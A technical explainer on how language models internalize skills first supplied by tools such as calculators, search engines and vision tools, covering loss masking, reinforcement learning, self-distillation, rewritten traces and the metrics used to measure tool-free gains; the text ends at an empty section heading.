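# How language models absorb skills first supplied by tools

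## What it means for a model to internalize a tool's skill

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its abilities without tools depend on its weights, the numbers that training sets. Developers also connect models to tools such as calculators, code interpreters, search engines, and programs that measure depth in a photograph. With a tool, a model can answer questions that it gets wrong alone. Developers then often train the model, or its successor, on records of that tool use, and sometimes the trained model does better even without the tool. Researchers call this internalization, meaning that part of what the tool contributed has passed into the weights.

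A tool call is text in an agreed format. In the arithmetic experiments of *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026), the model writes the word "CALCULATOR", a colon and an expression, and the software around the model (its harness) computes the expression and uses the result as the answer. In most other set-ups, the harness adds the result to the model's context and the model continues writing. The returned text or image is called the observation. A tool trace is the whole record. *SpatialCLI* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of vision tools, represents the core of a trace as a series of triples (z, a, o), where z is reasoning, a is the tool call that follows it, and o is the observation the call returns. The final answer comes after the last triple.

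Three kinds of training matter here. Fine-tuning adjusts an existing model's weights to make the tokens of a chosen set of texts more probable. In distillation, another model, the teacher, provides the training material. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, had a 397-billion-parameter model solve tasks with tools, discarded the traces with failed calls or wrong answers, and fine-tuned much smaller models on the rest. In reinforcement learning, the model has no text to copy. It attempts each task several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more probable.

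### What a calculator can leave behind

Take a model that has to multiply 4,327 by 6,581 and has a calculator. It has good reason to use one. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, found that all the frontier models they tested add less accurately as the numbers get longer, and in *BeyondBench* (2025), which tested nine models with and without tools, a calculator brought a gain of 15.8% on multiplication. Suppose the developers collect thousands of calculator traces, train the model on them, and then remove the calculator. Training may have had any of these results:

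- The model produces 28,475,987 directly, as the next tokens after the question.
- It writes out the long multiplication (4,327 + 346,160 + 2,163,500 + 25,962,000) and adds up.
- It has only become better at calling the calculator, with cleaner expressions at better moments, and without one it multiplies as badly as before.
- It writes a calculator call and then makes up the "calculator result" itself.

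A model that has trained with a calculator may later give products directly or write out long multiplication. Both count as internalization if the training caused them, because the model can now multiply without the tool. These two abilities are not equally easy to learn. A calculator trace contains the two factors and the product but no working. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), Bai, Pres and colleagues trained a two-layer model on examples of that form, and it got less than 1% of four-digit by four-digit products right. It never learned the middle digits, which depend on many pairs of digits at once. A twelve-layer model did no better. A two-layer model did reach 100% when its training examples at first included the written steps and the researchers removed a few more at each pass through the data. That method comes from *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024),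 which also uses the term internalizing, but for moving written working into the weights, with no tool involved.

Larger models are better at multiplying without writing out the steps. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-397B reaches 90.6% accuracy on four-digit multiplication when it is shown ten solved examples and must answer immediately. So a model's weights can encode the ability to multiply directly, but training on calculator traces alone seems unlikely to be an efficient way to teach it.

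A model that only gets better at calling a tool has not internalized the tool's skill. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), two models trained in tool use scored 91.4% and 85.6% on grade-school word problems without tools, compared with 91.6% and 85.3% before training. The paper presents this as good news because the models lost nothing, but they also gained nothing that showed up on this benchmark. Zhou and colleagues got a similar result when they fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model only on tool traces in their original form. Its score on their spatial benchmark rose from 66.5% to 89.0% with the tools, but only from 35.3% to 42.2% without them.

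A model trained with a tool may make up the tool's result when the tool is missing. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes models fine-tuned on solutions with calculator annotations such as "12*8=96". Training covered every token, so the models learned to write the 96 as well as the 12*8, and at test time a calculator overrode whatever number the model would have written. Without the calculator, such a model still fills in a number. If that number is reliably right, the model has internalized the skill, because it does the multiplication in its weights and the calculator format is incidental. If the number is wrong, the model has learned the format but not the multiplication. This is worse than an ordinary mistake because a reader may take the number for real calculator output.

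### Calling, documentation and function

These results involve three different things that training can put in the weights. One is when and how to call the tool, which can vary independently of skill at arithmetic. In *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, a student model at first called the calculator in 12.2% of cases and its teacher in 1.4%. Under an earlier wording of the prompt, the same student never called it.

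A model can also internalize a tool's documentation, which describes what the tool does and which inputs it accepts. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) use "tool-internalized" in this sense in *TInR*. They give each of several thousand tools its own token and train the model to name the token from the documentation, recite the documentation from the token, and pick the right tools for a user's request. After this training, the prompt need not describe the tools, but the model still calls them and gets their outputs from outside. A model that internalized a calculator this way would know its operators and syntax but still be unable to multiply on its own.

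A model can learn to perform the tool's function itself, such as multiplication. When the question is what a model can do alone, internalization means that training on tool use causes a lasting improvement in performance without the tool, one that equal training without the tool would not have produced.

### Supplied and elicited capability

How much there is to internalize depends on what the tool contributed. A tool supplies a capability if success depends on computation or information that the tool provides and the model lacks. It elicits a capability if the model could already succeed alone, and the tool, or just the format that comes with it, leads it to do so.

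To use a calculator on a word problem, a model has to write the problem out as a series of expressions, which is useful in itself. Cobbe and colleagues found that a six-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of their problems when it wrote full solutions and 5.2% when they fine-tuned it to give only the final answer. Some of the improvement that seems to come from the calculator may therefore come from writing out the steps.

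Even for bare multiplication the label depends on how much the model may write. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5 got 97.8% of multiplications right with maximal reasoning and 14.2% with minimal reasoning. Give the minimal version a calculator and the calculator appears to supply multiplication, yet the same weights can do nearly all of it given room to work. The label also shifts from one model generation to the next. In the informal test *LLM Mental Math*, updated in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got 35 out of 35 products right, the longest of them with nine-digit factors. (A score like that does not separate products that come at once from products that a model works out at length.)

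A rough way to test whether a tool supplies a capability or elicits it is to let the model try many times without the tool. Cobbe and colleagues count the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 100 guesses. If the right product appears in a few of the 100, the model already had at least part of the capability, and the calculator mostly elicits it. If the right product never appears, it is more accurate to say the calculator supplies the capability. The test works well for eight-digit products, which are very hard to guess, but badly for multiple-choice questions because a model can often get them right by luck.

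### The measures

A checkpoint is one saved state of a model's weights. Its tool-free accuracy is its score without tools, and its tool-available accuracy is its score when it may call them, whether or not it does. The tool gap is tool-available accuracy minus tool-free accuracy. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap this way for a tool that crops and enlarges parts of an image. The prompt for the tool-free test must not mention the tool, because describing it while forbidding its use can lower accuracy. In the paper, accuracy fell by 5.8 points for one model and 13.0 for another. The gap can also be negative, as it was for the paper's Qwen2.5-VL, which scored 48.4% without the tool and 42.2% with it available.

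Here are invented figures for the calculator model on 100 multiplication problems. The last row gives results for a copy of the model that practised the same problems for just as long but never had a calculator.

| | Tool-free | Tool-available | Tool gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| After training with the calculator | 50 | 90 | 40 |
| After equal training without it | 45 | not measured | – |

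The retained share is the gain in tool-free accuracy during training, divided by the difference between the trained model's score with the tool and the untrained model's score without it. Here it is (50 − 30) / (90 − 30), so one third of the combined gain from training and the calculator remains without the calculator. In a real case, the eight-billion-parameter model of Zhou and colleagues began at 29.3% without tools on MindCube, a test of spatial reasoning. After their full training, it reached 84.6% with tools and 73.8% without, so its retained share is 44.5 / 55.3, about 80%. The version they fine-tuned only on original tool traces has a retained share of 6.9 / 53.7, about 13%, on their own benchmark.

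The retained share does not show where the gain came from. In the invented example, the copy without a calculator reached 45, so practice alone accounts for 15 of the 20 points, and internalization for 5 at most. The same caution applies to Zhou and colleagues' results. On their own benchmark, full training raised tool-free accuracy from 35.3% to 72.7%, but training on only the final answers raised it to 52.7%, which is 17.4 of the 37.4 points with no tool output in the training text. The comparison is inexact because the two versions learned from very different amounts of text, but it gives an idea of how large the correction can be.

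The tool gap is even more misleading, because it can shrink when the model has absorbed nothing from the tool. Suppose a model starts at 40 without the calculator and 90 with it, and ends at 70 and 92. The gap has fallen from 50 points to 22. But if a copy trained without a calculator also ends at 70, training with the calculator added nothing to the model's score without it. Ordinary training can produce the whole improvement. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), models saw the steps of grade-school multiplication in only a fraction of their first training examples (a tenth or a quarter, for instance) and got almost nothing right. Reinforcement learning then took them to 100%, with no calculator at any stage. A calculator gap measured over that run would have closed completely.

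Ma and colleagues ran the comparison for their image tool. On Qwen3-VL, tool-free accuracy rose faster than tool-available accuracy, so the gap narrowed. But a run of the same length without the tool ended at a tool-free accuracy of 0.678, against 0.681 for the run with it. For Qwen2.5-VL the figures were 0.644 without the tool and 0.636 with it. Training without the tool therefore produced nearly all of the tool-free gain. A widening gap doesn't rule out internalization either. In the table above, the gap widens from 30 to 40 even though the model internalizes up to 5 points of multiplication, because it learned to call the calculator faster than it learned to do without it. A claim of internalization therefore needs a matched run without the tool, with the same starting checkpoint, questions and amount of training.

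*Tool-to-Self* (Cui, Dong and colleagues, 2026) defines an internalization rate that includes a comparison with the matched run. It considers only tool-repairable questions, which the model at first gets wrong alone but right when it sees the tool's result. The rate is the share of these questions that the tool-trained checkpoint solves without tools and the matched checkpoint does not. Suppose 60 of the 100 problems are repairable. Without a calculator, the tool-trained model now solves 22 of them and the matched model solves 17, including 10 that both solve. That leaves 12 that only the tool-trained model solves, so the rate is 12 / 60, or 20%.

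The rate ignores the 7 problems that only the matched model solves. Subtracting them leaves the tool-trained model ahead by 5 problems in 60, about 8%. Because the rate counts only the problems that the tool-trained model solves and the matched model misses, it can never fall below zero, and chance alone will push it above. Two runs without any tool, identical except for their random seeds, would each solve some problems that the other misses. If, out of 60 problems, one run solves 6 that the other misses, the noise floor is 10%, and only the part of the rate above that is evidence about the calculator. Cui and colleagues put their own noise floor at about 2%.

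## Which parts of a tool trace the model learns from

When developers train a model on a tool trace, they usually let it learn from the tokens it wrote and leave the tool's output out of the training objective, though the model still reads that output as context. This is called loss masking. It matters for internalization because a tool's skill, such as a calculator's arithmetic, shows in the output that is masked. The table below shows how three common kinds of training affect each part of a short calculator trace.

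| Part of the trace | Text | Fine-tuning, observation included | Fine-tuning, observation masked | Reinforcement learning, observation masked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question | A crate holds 4,327 screws. How many do 6,581 crates hold? | Context only | Context only | Context only |
| Reasoning | I need 4,327 × 6,581. | More probable | More probable | More probable if the attempt beat expectations, less if it fell short |
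| Call | CALCULATOR: 4327 × 6581 | More probable | More probable | Same as reasoning |
| Observation | 28475987 | More probable | Context only | Context only |
| Conclusion | They hold 28,475,987 screws. | More probable | More probable | Same as reasoning |

### Fine-tuning with and without the observation

Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, write both versions of fine-tuning as one formula:

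loss = −(W + λR) / (w + λr)

W is the sum of the log-probabilities the model gives to the w tokens it should learn to write (reasoning, calls and conclusions). R is the same sum for the r tokens the tool returned. Training lowers the loss by raising these probabilities. Every token counts equally when λ = 1, and the loss ignores the tool's tokens when λ = 0.

Suppose after the call the model gives the digits 28475987 a probability of 1%. With λ = 1, this adds −ln(0.01), about 4.6, to the top of the fraction. The model can reduce that amount only by getting better at predicting the product from the two factors, which is multiplication. With λ = 0, the observation adds nothing, however well the model predicts it. The product appears again in the conclusion, but there the model can copy it from a few tokens earlier.

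The calculator annotations of Cobbe and colleagues correspond to λ = 1. Zhou and colleagues used λ = 0 in their first round of fine-tuning. Including the observation pushes the model to learn multiplication, but the model has to produce the whole product at once. The small models of Bai and colleagues failed to learn from examples in this form.

### Reinforcement learning

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained models to answer questions with a search engine over Wikipedia. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if its final answer exactly matches the reference answer, and 0 otherwise. Training maximizes

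J = average over attempts of (1 / ΣIₜ) · Σ Iₜ · min(ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 0.8, 1.2) · Aₜ)

where the sums run over the tokens t of an attempt. Iₜ is the mask: 1 for a token that the model wrote and 0 for a token that the search engine returned. Aₜ is the advantage, a measure of how much better the attempt went than expected. ρₜ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clipping stops training from pushing a token further once its probability has moved 20% in the intended direction. One version of the method also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and Jin and colleagues mask the retrieved tokens there too.

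In that version, called GRPO, the model answers each question several times, and an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If two of five attempts are right, the average is 0.4, so the right attempts get +0.6 and the wrong ones −0.4 (before any rescaling). Every token the model wrote in an attempt gets the same advantage. A successful calculator attempt therefore makes its reasoning, call and conclusion more probable, but not the product the calculator returned.

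### Why developers mask the observation

The formula for reinforcement learning assumes that the model chose the tokens it learns from. Suppose the model calls the calculator correctly, receives 28475987 and then miscopies it, so the attempt gets no reward. Unless the calculator's output is masked, training would make the correct product less probable after that call. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, therefore treats masking as a rule for both reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. *R1-Searcher* (2025) masks retrieved documents because the model is not supposed to write them. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to query databases, adds that learning from returned rows would reward the model for memorizing a particular database.

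Jin and colleagues tested the mask on seven question-answering datasets. Their seven-billion-parameter model averaged 0.431 with the mask and 0.343 without it, and their three-billion-parameter model averaged 0.303 with it and 0.262 without. The smaller model did slightly better without the mask on two of the datasets, Musique and Bamboogle, so the benefit was not quite as consistent as the paper claims. *ZeroSearch* (2025), which replaces the search engine with a language model during training, reports a smaller benefit, with a score of 36.07 using the mask and 34.53 without it.

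Masking may help for reasons beyond the text coming from outside the model. In *SSRL* (2025), the model writes the "retrieved" information itself, and masking that text still improved performance.

The Search-R1 scores come from models that could search, so they are evidence that masking helps a model use a search engine, but they don't measure how well it answers without one. They also cover only one way of learning from observations, in which the reward determines whether training makes the returned text more or less probable.

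*ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) took a different approach with models that type commands in a terminal and read the output. The researchers kept the mask in the reinforcement learning objective and added a separate fine-tuning loss on the terminal's output, so real output becomes more probable even when the attempt fails. To measure what the models had learned about terminals, they computed the average of −log p over the output tokens in another model's traces, where lower means better prediction.

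Ordinary reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-parameter model's success rate on held-out tasks from 35.3% to 60.3% but barely changed its prediction of terminal output. With the added loss, the prediction error fell from 0.24 to 0.07, and the success rate reached 65.0%. This is good evidence that, as the formula suggests, a model trained with the mask on learns to continue from a tool's result but gets no direct signal to produce it.

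Masked fine-tuning can even make a model worse at predicting results. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50,000 terminal traces, in which about 45% of the tokens were observations. The masked version predicted terminal output less well than the original model. They also compared the directions in which training on the model's own tokens and training on the observations would move the weights. At first the directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.83 (1 would mean identical directions), but the similarity fell to the level of noise within 10 to 20 of the 781 training steps. Learning to give commands therefore helped the model predict their results only at the start.

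It is less clear whether training on observations helps. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models with and without training on observations, then gave both versions the same reinforcement learning. Their four-billion-parameter model solved 7.2% of terminal tasks on a single try with observation training and 5.6% without it. The eight-billion-parameter model solved 11.0% with it and 12.3% without it, but when given 16 tries, the version trained on observations solved more tasks (27.0% against 23.6%). Shrivastava and colleagues found that adding a loss for predicting observations worked only at a small weight, between 0.01 and 0.05. At 0.2, training could collapse into attempts that produced predictable, useless output. *Model What Matters* (2026) reports that training models to predict whole observations sometimes does worse than reinforcement learning alone, and proposes training only on the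 parts that matter for later decisions.

All these task scores come from models that still had their tools. Cui and colleagues provide more relevant evidence about tool-free performance. When they removed observation prediction from the first stage of training, the internalization rate dropped sharply.

### Indirect signals that survive masking

The mask covers the tool's output, but if the model restates that output in its own words, it learns from those words. In an example from Jin and colleagues, their model is asked where the singer behind a fragrance called Curious was born. It searches, finds that the singer is Britney Spears, searches again and writes that she was born in McComb, Mississippi. The retrieved passages are masked, but the model wrote the sentence about McComb itself, so training makes that sentence more probable if the final answer is correct. *R-Search* (2025) deliberately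 trains on such restatements. Its model writes out the relevant evidence after searching, and training includes that text while masking the documents.

Some of the fact may reach the weights this way. The effect is probably small, because the model learns the sentence with the passage in its context and can simply copy it. The effect seems even weaker for the calculator, since repeating eight digits takes no arithmetic. A model that checks the result ("4,000 × 7,000 is 28 million, so this looks right") at least practises estimation.

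A model can also earn the reward without calling the tool. The prompt in *Search-R1* allows it to answer directly when it needs no more information, and the reward depends only on the answer. In five attempts at the multiplication problem, for example, the model might get the right answer three times with the calculator and once by writing out the long multiplication, and guess wrong once. The average reward is then 0.8, so each correct attempt gets +0.2 and the wrong guess gets −0.8. Training reinforces the long multiplication as much as it reinforces each calculator attempt.

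This follows from the objective, but I don't know of an experiment that isolates it. The effect may also fade, for two reasons. If calling the tool is more reliable than working by hand, calls will earn more reward and gradually replace unaided attempts. In *Search-R1*, the number of searches did rise during training. Also, if all five attempts are right, which a calculator makes likely, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

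Finally, a tool can help early in training by making success more common. Shrivastava and colleagues report that their eight-billion-parameter model often solved the task in fewer than 15% of its attempts, which leaves few successes to reinforce. With a calculator, a model that sets up a word problem correctly gets the reward even if it cannot multiply. Training then reinforces the set-up, which is also useful without a calculator.

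Cui and colleagues saw this kind of head start with image tools. They ran reinforcement learning four times with tools and four times without, from the same checkpoint and on the same data. The models with tools learned faster and peaked at a score of 0.76, against 0.72 without, but then declined while the models without tools kept improving.

### Distillation from a copy that sees the result

Distillation can give the model a direct signal about a tool's result without training it to reproduce the observation. The teacher is a copy of the model that sees the result, and the student is the model without access to it. Training brings the student's predictions closer to the teacher's.

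An older method, context distillation, does this with prompts. For example, the teacher is instructed to answer concisely, and the student learns to answer that way without the instruction. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) describes context distillation as moving prompted behaviour into the weights. Vapnik and Vashist introduced a related idea in 2009, learning with privileged information, which is available during training but not when the model is used.

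In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Robert and Qader (2026) trace how researchers combined these ideas with training on the student's own attempts. A student that only copies a teacher's correct text learns little about how to continue after its own mistakes. Methods that compare the teacher and student on the student's text avoid this, but they originally needed a larger model as teacher. In 2026, two groups independently proposed using the same model as the teacher and giving it extra information. On-Policy Self-Distillation shows the teacher a reference solution, while Self-Distillation Policy Optimization shows it feedback such as the error message from running the student's code.

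That feedback is already a kind of tool result. Cui and colleagues go further and use the output of the tool the student called. When training withholds the tool, the student generates its own version of the output, while the teacher receives the real one. The researchers skip attempts where the teacher answers incorrectly even with the real output.

For the calculator, the procedure is as follows:

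1. The student attempts the problem without the calculator.
2. The teacher, with the product in view, reads the same attempt and gives its probabilities for the next token at each position.
3. Training adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The loss is the average over positions n of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

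KL(Tₙ ‖ Sₙ) = Σᵥ Tₙ(v) · log(Tₙ(v) / Sₙ(v))

Here v runs over every token in the vocabulary. Tₙ is the teacher's prediction given the question, the tool result and the attempt so far. Sₙ is the student's prediction given the same context without the tool result. Suppose the student has written "4,327 × 6,581 = 2" and gives the correct next digit, 8, a probability of 0.20, while the teacher gives it 0.98. If we treat all other tokens as one alternative, the divergence is 0.98 · ln(0.98/0.20) + 0.02 · ln(0.02/0.80), or about 1.48. Training raises the student's score for 8 in proportion to the difference between the two probabilities, 0.78.

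This is much more detailed than a single reward for the whole attempt. The divergence here puts the teacher first, which pushes the student to cover every output the teacher gives high probability. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) uses the reverse order in its version of self-distillation, so the student tends to concentrate on one option.

*PAST* (2026) proves that a well-informed teacher can still fail to teach, using a task in which any string of identical bits is correct. The student picks each bit at random. The teacher sees the last bit of the student's attempt and predicts that bit at every position, so it would always succeed on its own. But the student cannot know the last bit in advance. To the student, the teacher's prediction is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so the best way to imitate it is to keep picking each bit at random.

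Multiplication is more promising because the product follows from the two factors. However, a teacher that can see the product may favour writing it immediately, so the student learns to skip intermediate steps it still needs. Robert and Qader warn more generally that overly informative teachers can teach shortcuts the student cannot use later.

The table compares what each of the four kinds of training tends to produce once the calculator is removed. The last column is a judgment based on the training objectives and the evidence above.

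| Training route | What it makes more probable | Likely result without the calculator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning, observation masked | Reasoning, calls and conclusions like those in the traces | Better calls, but no better multiplication |
| Fine-tuning, observation included | The same, plus the product straight after the call | The correct product directly if the model can learn it, otherwise a made-up calculator result |
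| Reinforcement learning, observation masked | Everything the model wrote in attempts that beat the average | Mostly better calls, with some long multiplication if unaided attempts succeed |
| Privileged self-distillation | The next tokens that a copy with the result in view would predict | The product directly, or more accurate long multiplication if the attempts include working; a made-up result if the model learns to skip working it needs |

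## Training on tool traces rewritten without the tool

Fine-tuning on a raw tool trace either leaves the tool's result out of the loss or asks the model to produce the whole result at once. Developers can avoid both problems by changing the text. They turn each trace into an ordinary solution with no tool in it, and the student learns from every word. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. A model solves a large set of problems with tools.
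2. The developers keep the traces that end in the right answer.
3. A language model, the rewriter, turns the calls and results into plain reasoning.
4. The student trains on each question followed by its rewritten solution.

Suppose a trace calls a calculator to compute 4,327 × 6,581. A rewriter might replace the call and the product with long multiplication, so that the student learns small steps it can manage. The calculator returned only the product, so the rewriter has to supply the steps. A rewriter that gets them right can already multiply, and the calculator does little more than check the result.

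Some tools give an answer without any intermediate steps to write out. Suppose a depth-estimating network, given a photograph, returns 2.41 metres for a mug and 4.12 metres for a lamp. The rewritten trace can only state those distances and conclude that the mug is closer. To write that text without the tool, the student has to estimate depth from the image. This tolerates more error than computing an eight-digit product, because an estimate that is 10% off still puts the mug in front of the lamp.

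A student trained on a larger model's traces may pick up any of the abilities the larger model has, whether or not they came from a tool. Self-training removes the larger model by training the student on its own successful traces, but the correct answers used to select those traces still add outside information. A rise in tool-free accuracy can therefore come from the tool, the larger model, the answer labels, or practice at the task.

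### Two early versions

*Toolformer* (2023) gave an early sign that a model can keep some of what it learns from tool results when the tool is removed, although the researchers left the tool calls in the training text. They had GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, insert tool calls into ordinary web text, and kept the calls whose results made the following words easier to predict. They then fine-tuned GPT-J on the text with those calls and results included. To test it without tools, they set the probability of the token that opens a call to zero. The table shows accuracy on three sets of arithmetic word problems.

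| Test | Untrained | Trained on web text without calls | Trained with calls, tools disabled | Trained with calls, tools enabled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASDiv | 7.5 | 9.6 | 14.8 | 40.4 |
| SVAMP | 5.2 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 29.4 |
| MAWPS | 9.9 | 9.3 | 15.0 | 44.0 |

With its tools disabled, the model still beat the version trained without calls by 1.3 to 5.7 points. The paper suggests that seeing many calls and their results made the model better at mathematics. This is plausible, but the two versions were trained on slightly different text, because the researchers dropped passages in which no call proved useful. The effect is also small, with a retained share of 22% on ASDiv, 15% on MAWPS and 5% on SVAMP.

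Hu, Stretcu and colleagues added the rewriting step in *Visual Program Distillation* (2023). For each question about an image, the language model PaLM-2 writes five programs that call vision tools, such as an object detector and a depth estimator. The researchers run the programs and keep one whose output matches the human answer. PaLM-2 then rewrites the record of that run as reasoning. If the question is how many buses are yellow, the text describes finding the buses, checking the colour of each and counting the yellow ones. The student model learns to give the short answer under one prompt and to write out the reasoning under another.

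The researchers also trained a comparison model for the same number of steps on the same images, questions and answers, but without the reasoning from the program traces. The 55-billion-parameter student trained with the reasoning did better on nine of ten scores, but by only 0.7 points on average and 1.6 at most. The difference was larger in classifying memes as hateful or not, where accuracy was 77.6% with labels alone and 80.8% with labels and reasoning.

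Human raters also saw a larger difference than the benchmarks showed. On 600 questions, they judged the student's answers correct 16.7% more often than the comparison model's. Hu and colleagues attribute the larger difference to ambiguous questions, where benchmark scoring counts some valid answers as wrong. Another possible reason is that the raters saw answers with explanations, while benchmark answers were just a word or a letter. Training on written reasoning may help more when the model can write out its reasoning.

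The student was also more accurate than the programs it learned from on all four datasets where the researchers compared them. It could surpass them because the labels were used to filter out reasoning from programs that gave wrong answers. On two of the datasets, sampling five programs instead of one raised the share of questions with a correct program by 45%. The student also learned from the labels directly, as answers. The comparison model separates the effect of the labels from that of the traces, but it cannot separate the effect of the vision tools from that of PaLM-2, which wrote both the programs and the reasoning.

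### Rewriting algebra

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Tool Knowledge into Language Models via Back-Translated Traces*, applied the method to mathematics, where the rewriter has to supply real working. They use one model, GPT-4.1-mini, in four roles:

- The solver plans a solution and calls functions from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra.
- The translator receives a function's description and inputs, but not its result, and solves that small problem in words.
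- The judge compares the translator's answer with SymPy's.
- The rephraser joins everything into one solution that does not mention software.

One problem is to count the circles of radius 3 that touch two given circles. The solver uses SymPy to solve x² + y² = 16 and (x − 2)² + y² = 16 together, and gets (1, √15) and (1, −√15). The translator subtracts one equation from the other to find x = 1, then substitutes to find y = ±√15. If the translator keeps failing on a call, the rephraser works from the untranslated call and its result.

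The solver answered 11,600 of about 25,000 problems correctly, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on the rewritten solutions. Without tools, the model's score rose from 7.8% to 10.0% on AIME, from 41.2% to 43.1% on Olympiad Bench and from 51.2% to 52.4% on AMC. It fell from 82.4% to 78.2% on MATH500 and from 95.5% to 91.1% on GSM8K. The model improved on the harder tests, but by less than it declined on the easier ones. AIME is also so short that a gain of 2.2 points may be only a problem or two.

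Huang and colleagues attribute the losses to overlong reasoning on easy problems, but their own example suggests ordinary damage from fine-tuning. Asked to add up the weights of some animals, the fine-tuned model garbles the word "beetle" and misstates how much heavier the snake is than the bird.

The only baseline is the student before training. Without a second student trained on GPT-4.1-mini's tool-free solutions, it is impossible to tell how much of the gain on hard problems came from SymPy. The design also limits SymPy's contribution, because GPT-4.1-mini could write all the working that passes the judge on its own. SymPy mainly checks the steps and helps the solver find a route to the answer. The translator failed most often on tasks such as solving inequalities and linear systems, where SymPy supplied something GPT-4.1-mini could not easily reproduce. In those cases, the rewritten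 solution gives a result without a derivation.

### SpatialCLI

Zhou and colleagues drew on *Visual Program Distillation* but collected the traces from the student model itself. The three stages of their method are Call, Learn and Internalize.

In the Call stage, the model gets four tools. They find objects in an image, trace their outlines, measure depth at chosen points, and report which way an object faces or how the camera moved between two images.

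In the Learn stage, the model learns to use the tools, first from about 2,000 correct traces by the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and then through reinforcement learning on about 10,000 tasks. At the end of this stage, the eight-billion-parameter model scored 91.3% with tools on SpatialCLI-Bench, the researchers' own benchmark. Without tools, it scored only 40.1%, not far above the 35.3% it started with.

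The Internalize stage then raised the tool-free score to 72.7%. The researchers collected about 42,000 successful traces from the student and had Qwen3.5 rewrite each one in two passes. In the first pass, Qwen3.5 went through the trace one call at a time, putting everything the tool returned into words and noting how this changed the evidence so far. It did not see the correct answer, and it could state only what the tool results, the student's own visual observations or the earlier notes supported. In the second pass, it saw the notes and the correct answer, and condensed the notes into a short chain of reasoning without adding any object, value or relation.

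Each trace gives two training examples. The tool-free example contains the task, the rewritten reasoning and the answer. The tool-using example keeps the original calls, with the tool's results masked. The student trains on both:

loss = L(tool-free) + λ · L(tool-using), with λ = 0.5

Each L is the average of −log p over the tokens the student should learn to write. Here λ weights a whole type of example, unlike the λ in the earlier fine-tuning formula. The table shows how changing the training text affected results on SpatialCLI-Bench.

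| Training of the 8B model | Without tools | With tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.3 | 66.5 |
| Answers only | 52.7 | 52.1 |
| Reasoning without tool evidence, plus answers | 45.0 | 42.2 |
| Tool-free examples only | 71.1 | 62.6 |
| Tool-using examples only | 42.2 | 89.0 |
| Both, rewritten in a single pass | 64.5 | 90.2 |
| Both, rewritten in two passes | 72.7 | 91.3 |

The tool-free examples produce nearly all of the gain in tool-free performance, and the tool-using examples keep the model competent with tools. A model trained only on tool-free examples used tools erratically. When the researchers lifted the usual limit of ten calls, it made an average of 51 on the questions where it called a tool. Weighting the tool-using examples too heavily lowers tool-free accuracy, which fell to 62.9% at λ = 1.5.

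Training a model on reasoning without tool evidence was less useful than training it without any reasoning. The model trained on this reasoning wrote an average of 5,646 tokens per question, compared with 274 for the full method, so the gain from rewritten traces does not come from longer reasoning.

The researchers also tested whether the model could imitate the tools. They gave it 1,000 new requests of the kind the tools handle, with no tools connected, and scored its output from 0 to 100 on how closely it matched the tool's real result. The average over the four tools rose from 45.6 to 61.6 during the Internalize stage. This is good evidence that some of the tools' skill entered the weights, because a model cannot score well on this test just by getting better at multiple-choice questions. Running the same test on the model trained only on answers would show how much of the rise depended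 on tool evidence.

### What stayed, skill by skill

The eight-billion-parameter model's retained share on MindCube was about 80%, as calculated earlier. The share varies widely between skills, as the table shows for two model sizes.

| Test | Skill | Retained share, 8B | Retained share, 27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BOPASK, rearrangement | Deciding where to move objects | 111% | 87% |
| BOPASK, trajectory | Planning a path | 98% | 88% |
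| MindCube | Understanding a scene from several views | 80% | 82% |
| SpatialCLI-Bench | Combining several skills | 67% | 66% |
| DA-2K | Comparing depth | 54% | 62% |
| MMSI, camera positions | Relating two camera positions | 23% | 16% |
| MMSI, camera motion | Working out how the camera moved | 66% | 11% |

A share above 100% means the trained model did better without tools than with them. On depth comparison, the 27-billion-parameter model rose from 75.0% to 85.5% without tools and reached 91.9% with them. On camera motion, it went from 40.5% to 41.9% without tools and 52.7% with them, so almost all of that improvement depended on the tool.

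The large difference between the two models' shares on camera motion could easily be chance. The scores move in steps of about 1.35 points, which suggests the test has 74 questions. If so, the 27B model answered only one more question correctly without tools, and the 8B model's 66% represents six more correct answers without tools, compared with nine more with them.

The training tasks explain part of the pattern. The two tests with the highest retained shares, MindCube and BOPASK, supplied most of the pool of 37,000 tasks, with 10,000 from MindCube's training set and 20,000 from BOPASK. Zhou and colleagues report that no test image or text appears in the training data, but the student had still practised thousands of similar questions. Neither DA-2K nor MMSI contributed training tasks. The 62% on DA-2K is therefore better evidence of a transferable skill than the 82% on MindCube, and the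 low shares on MMSI suggest that judging camera position and movement transferred poorly.

### Zooming only during training

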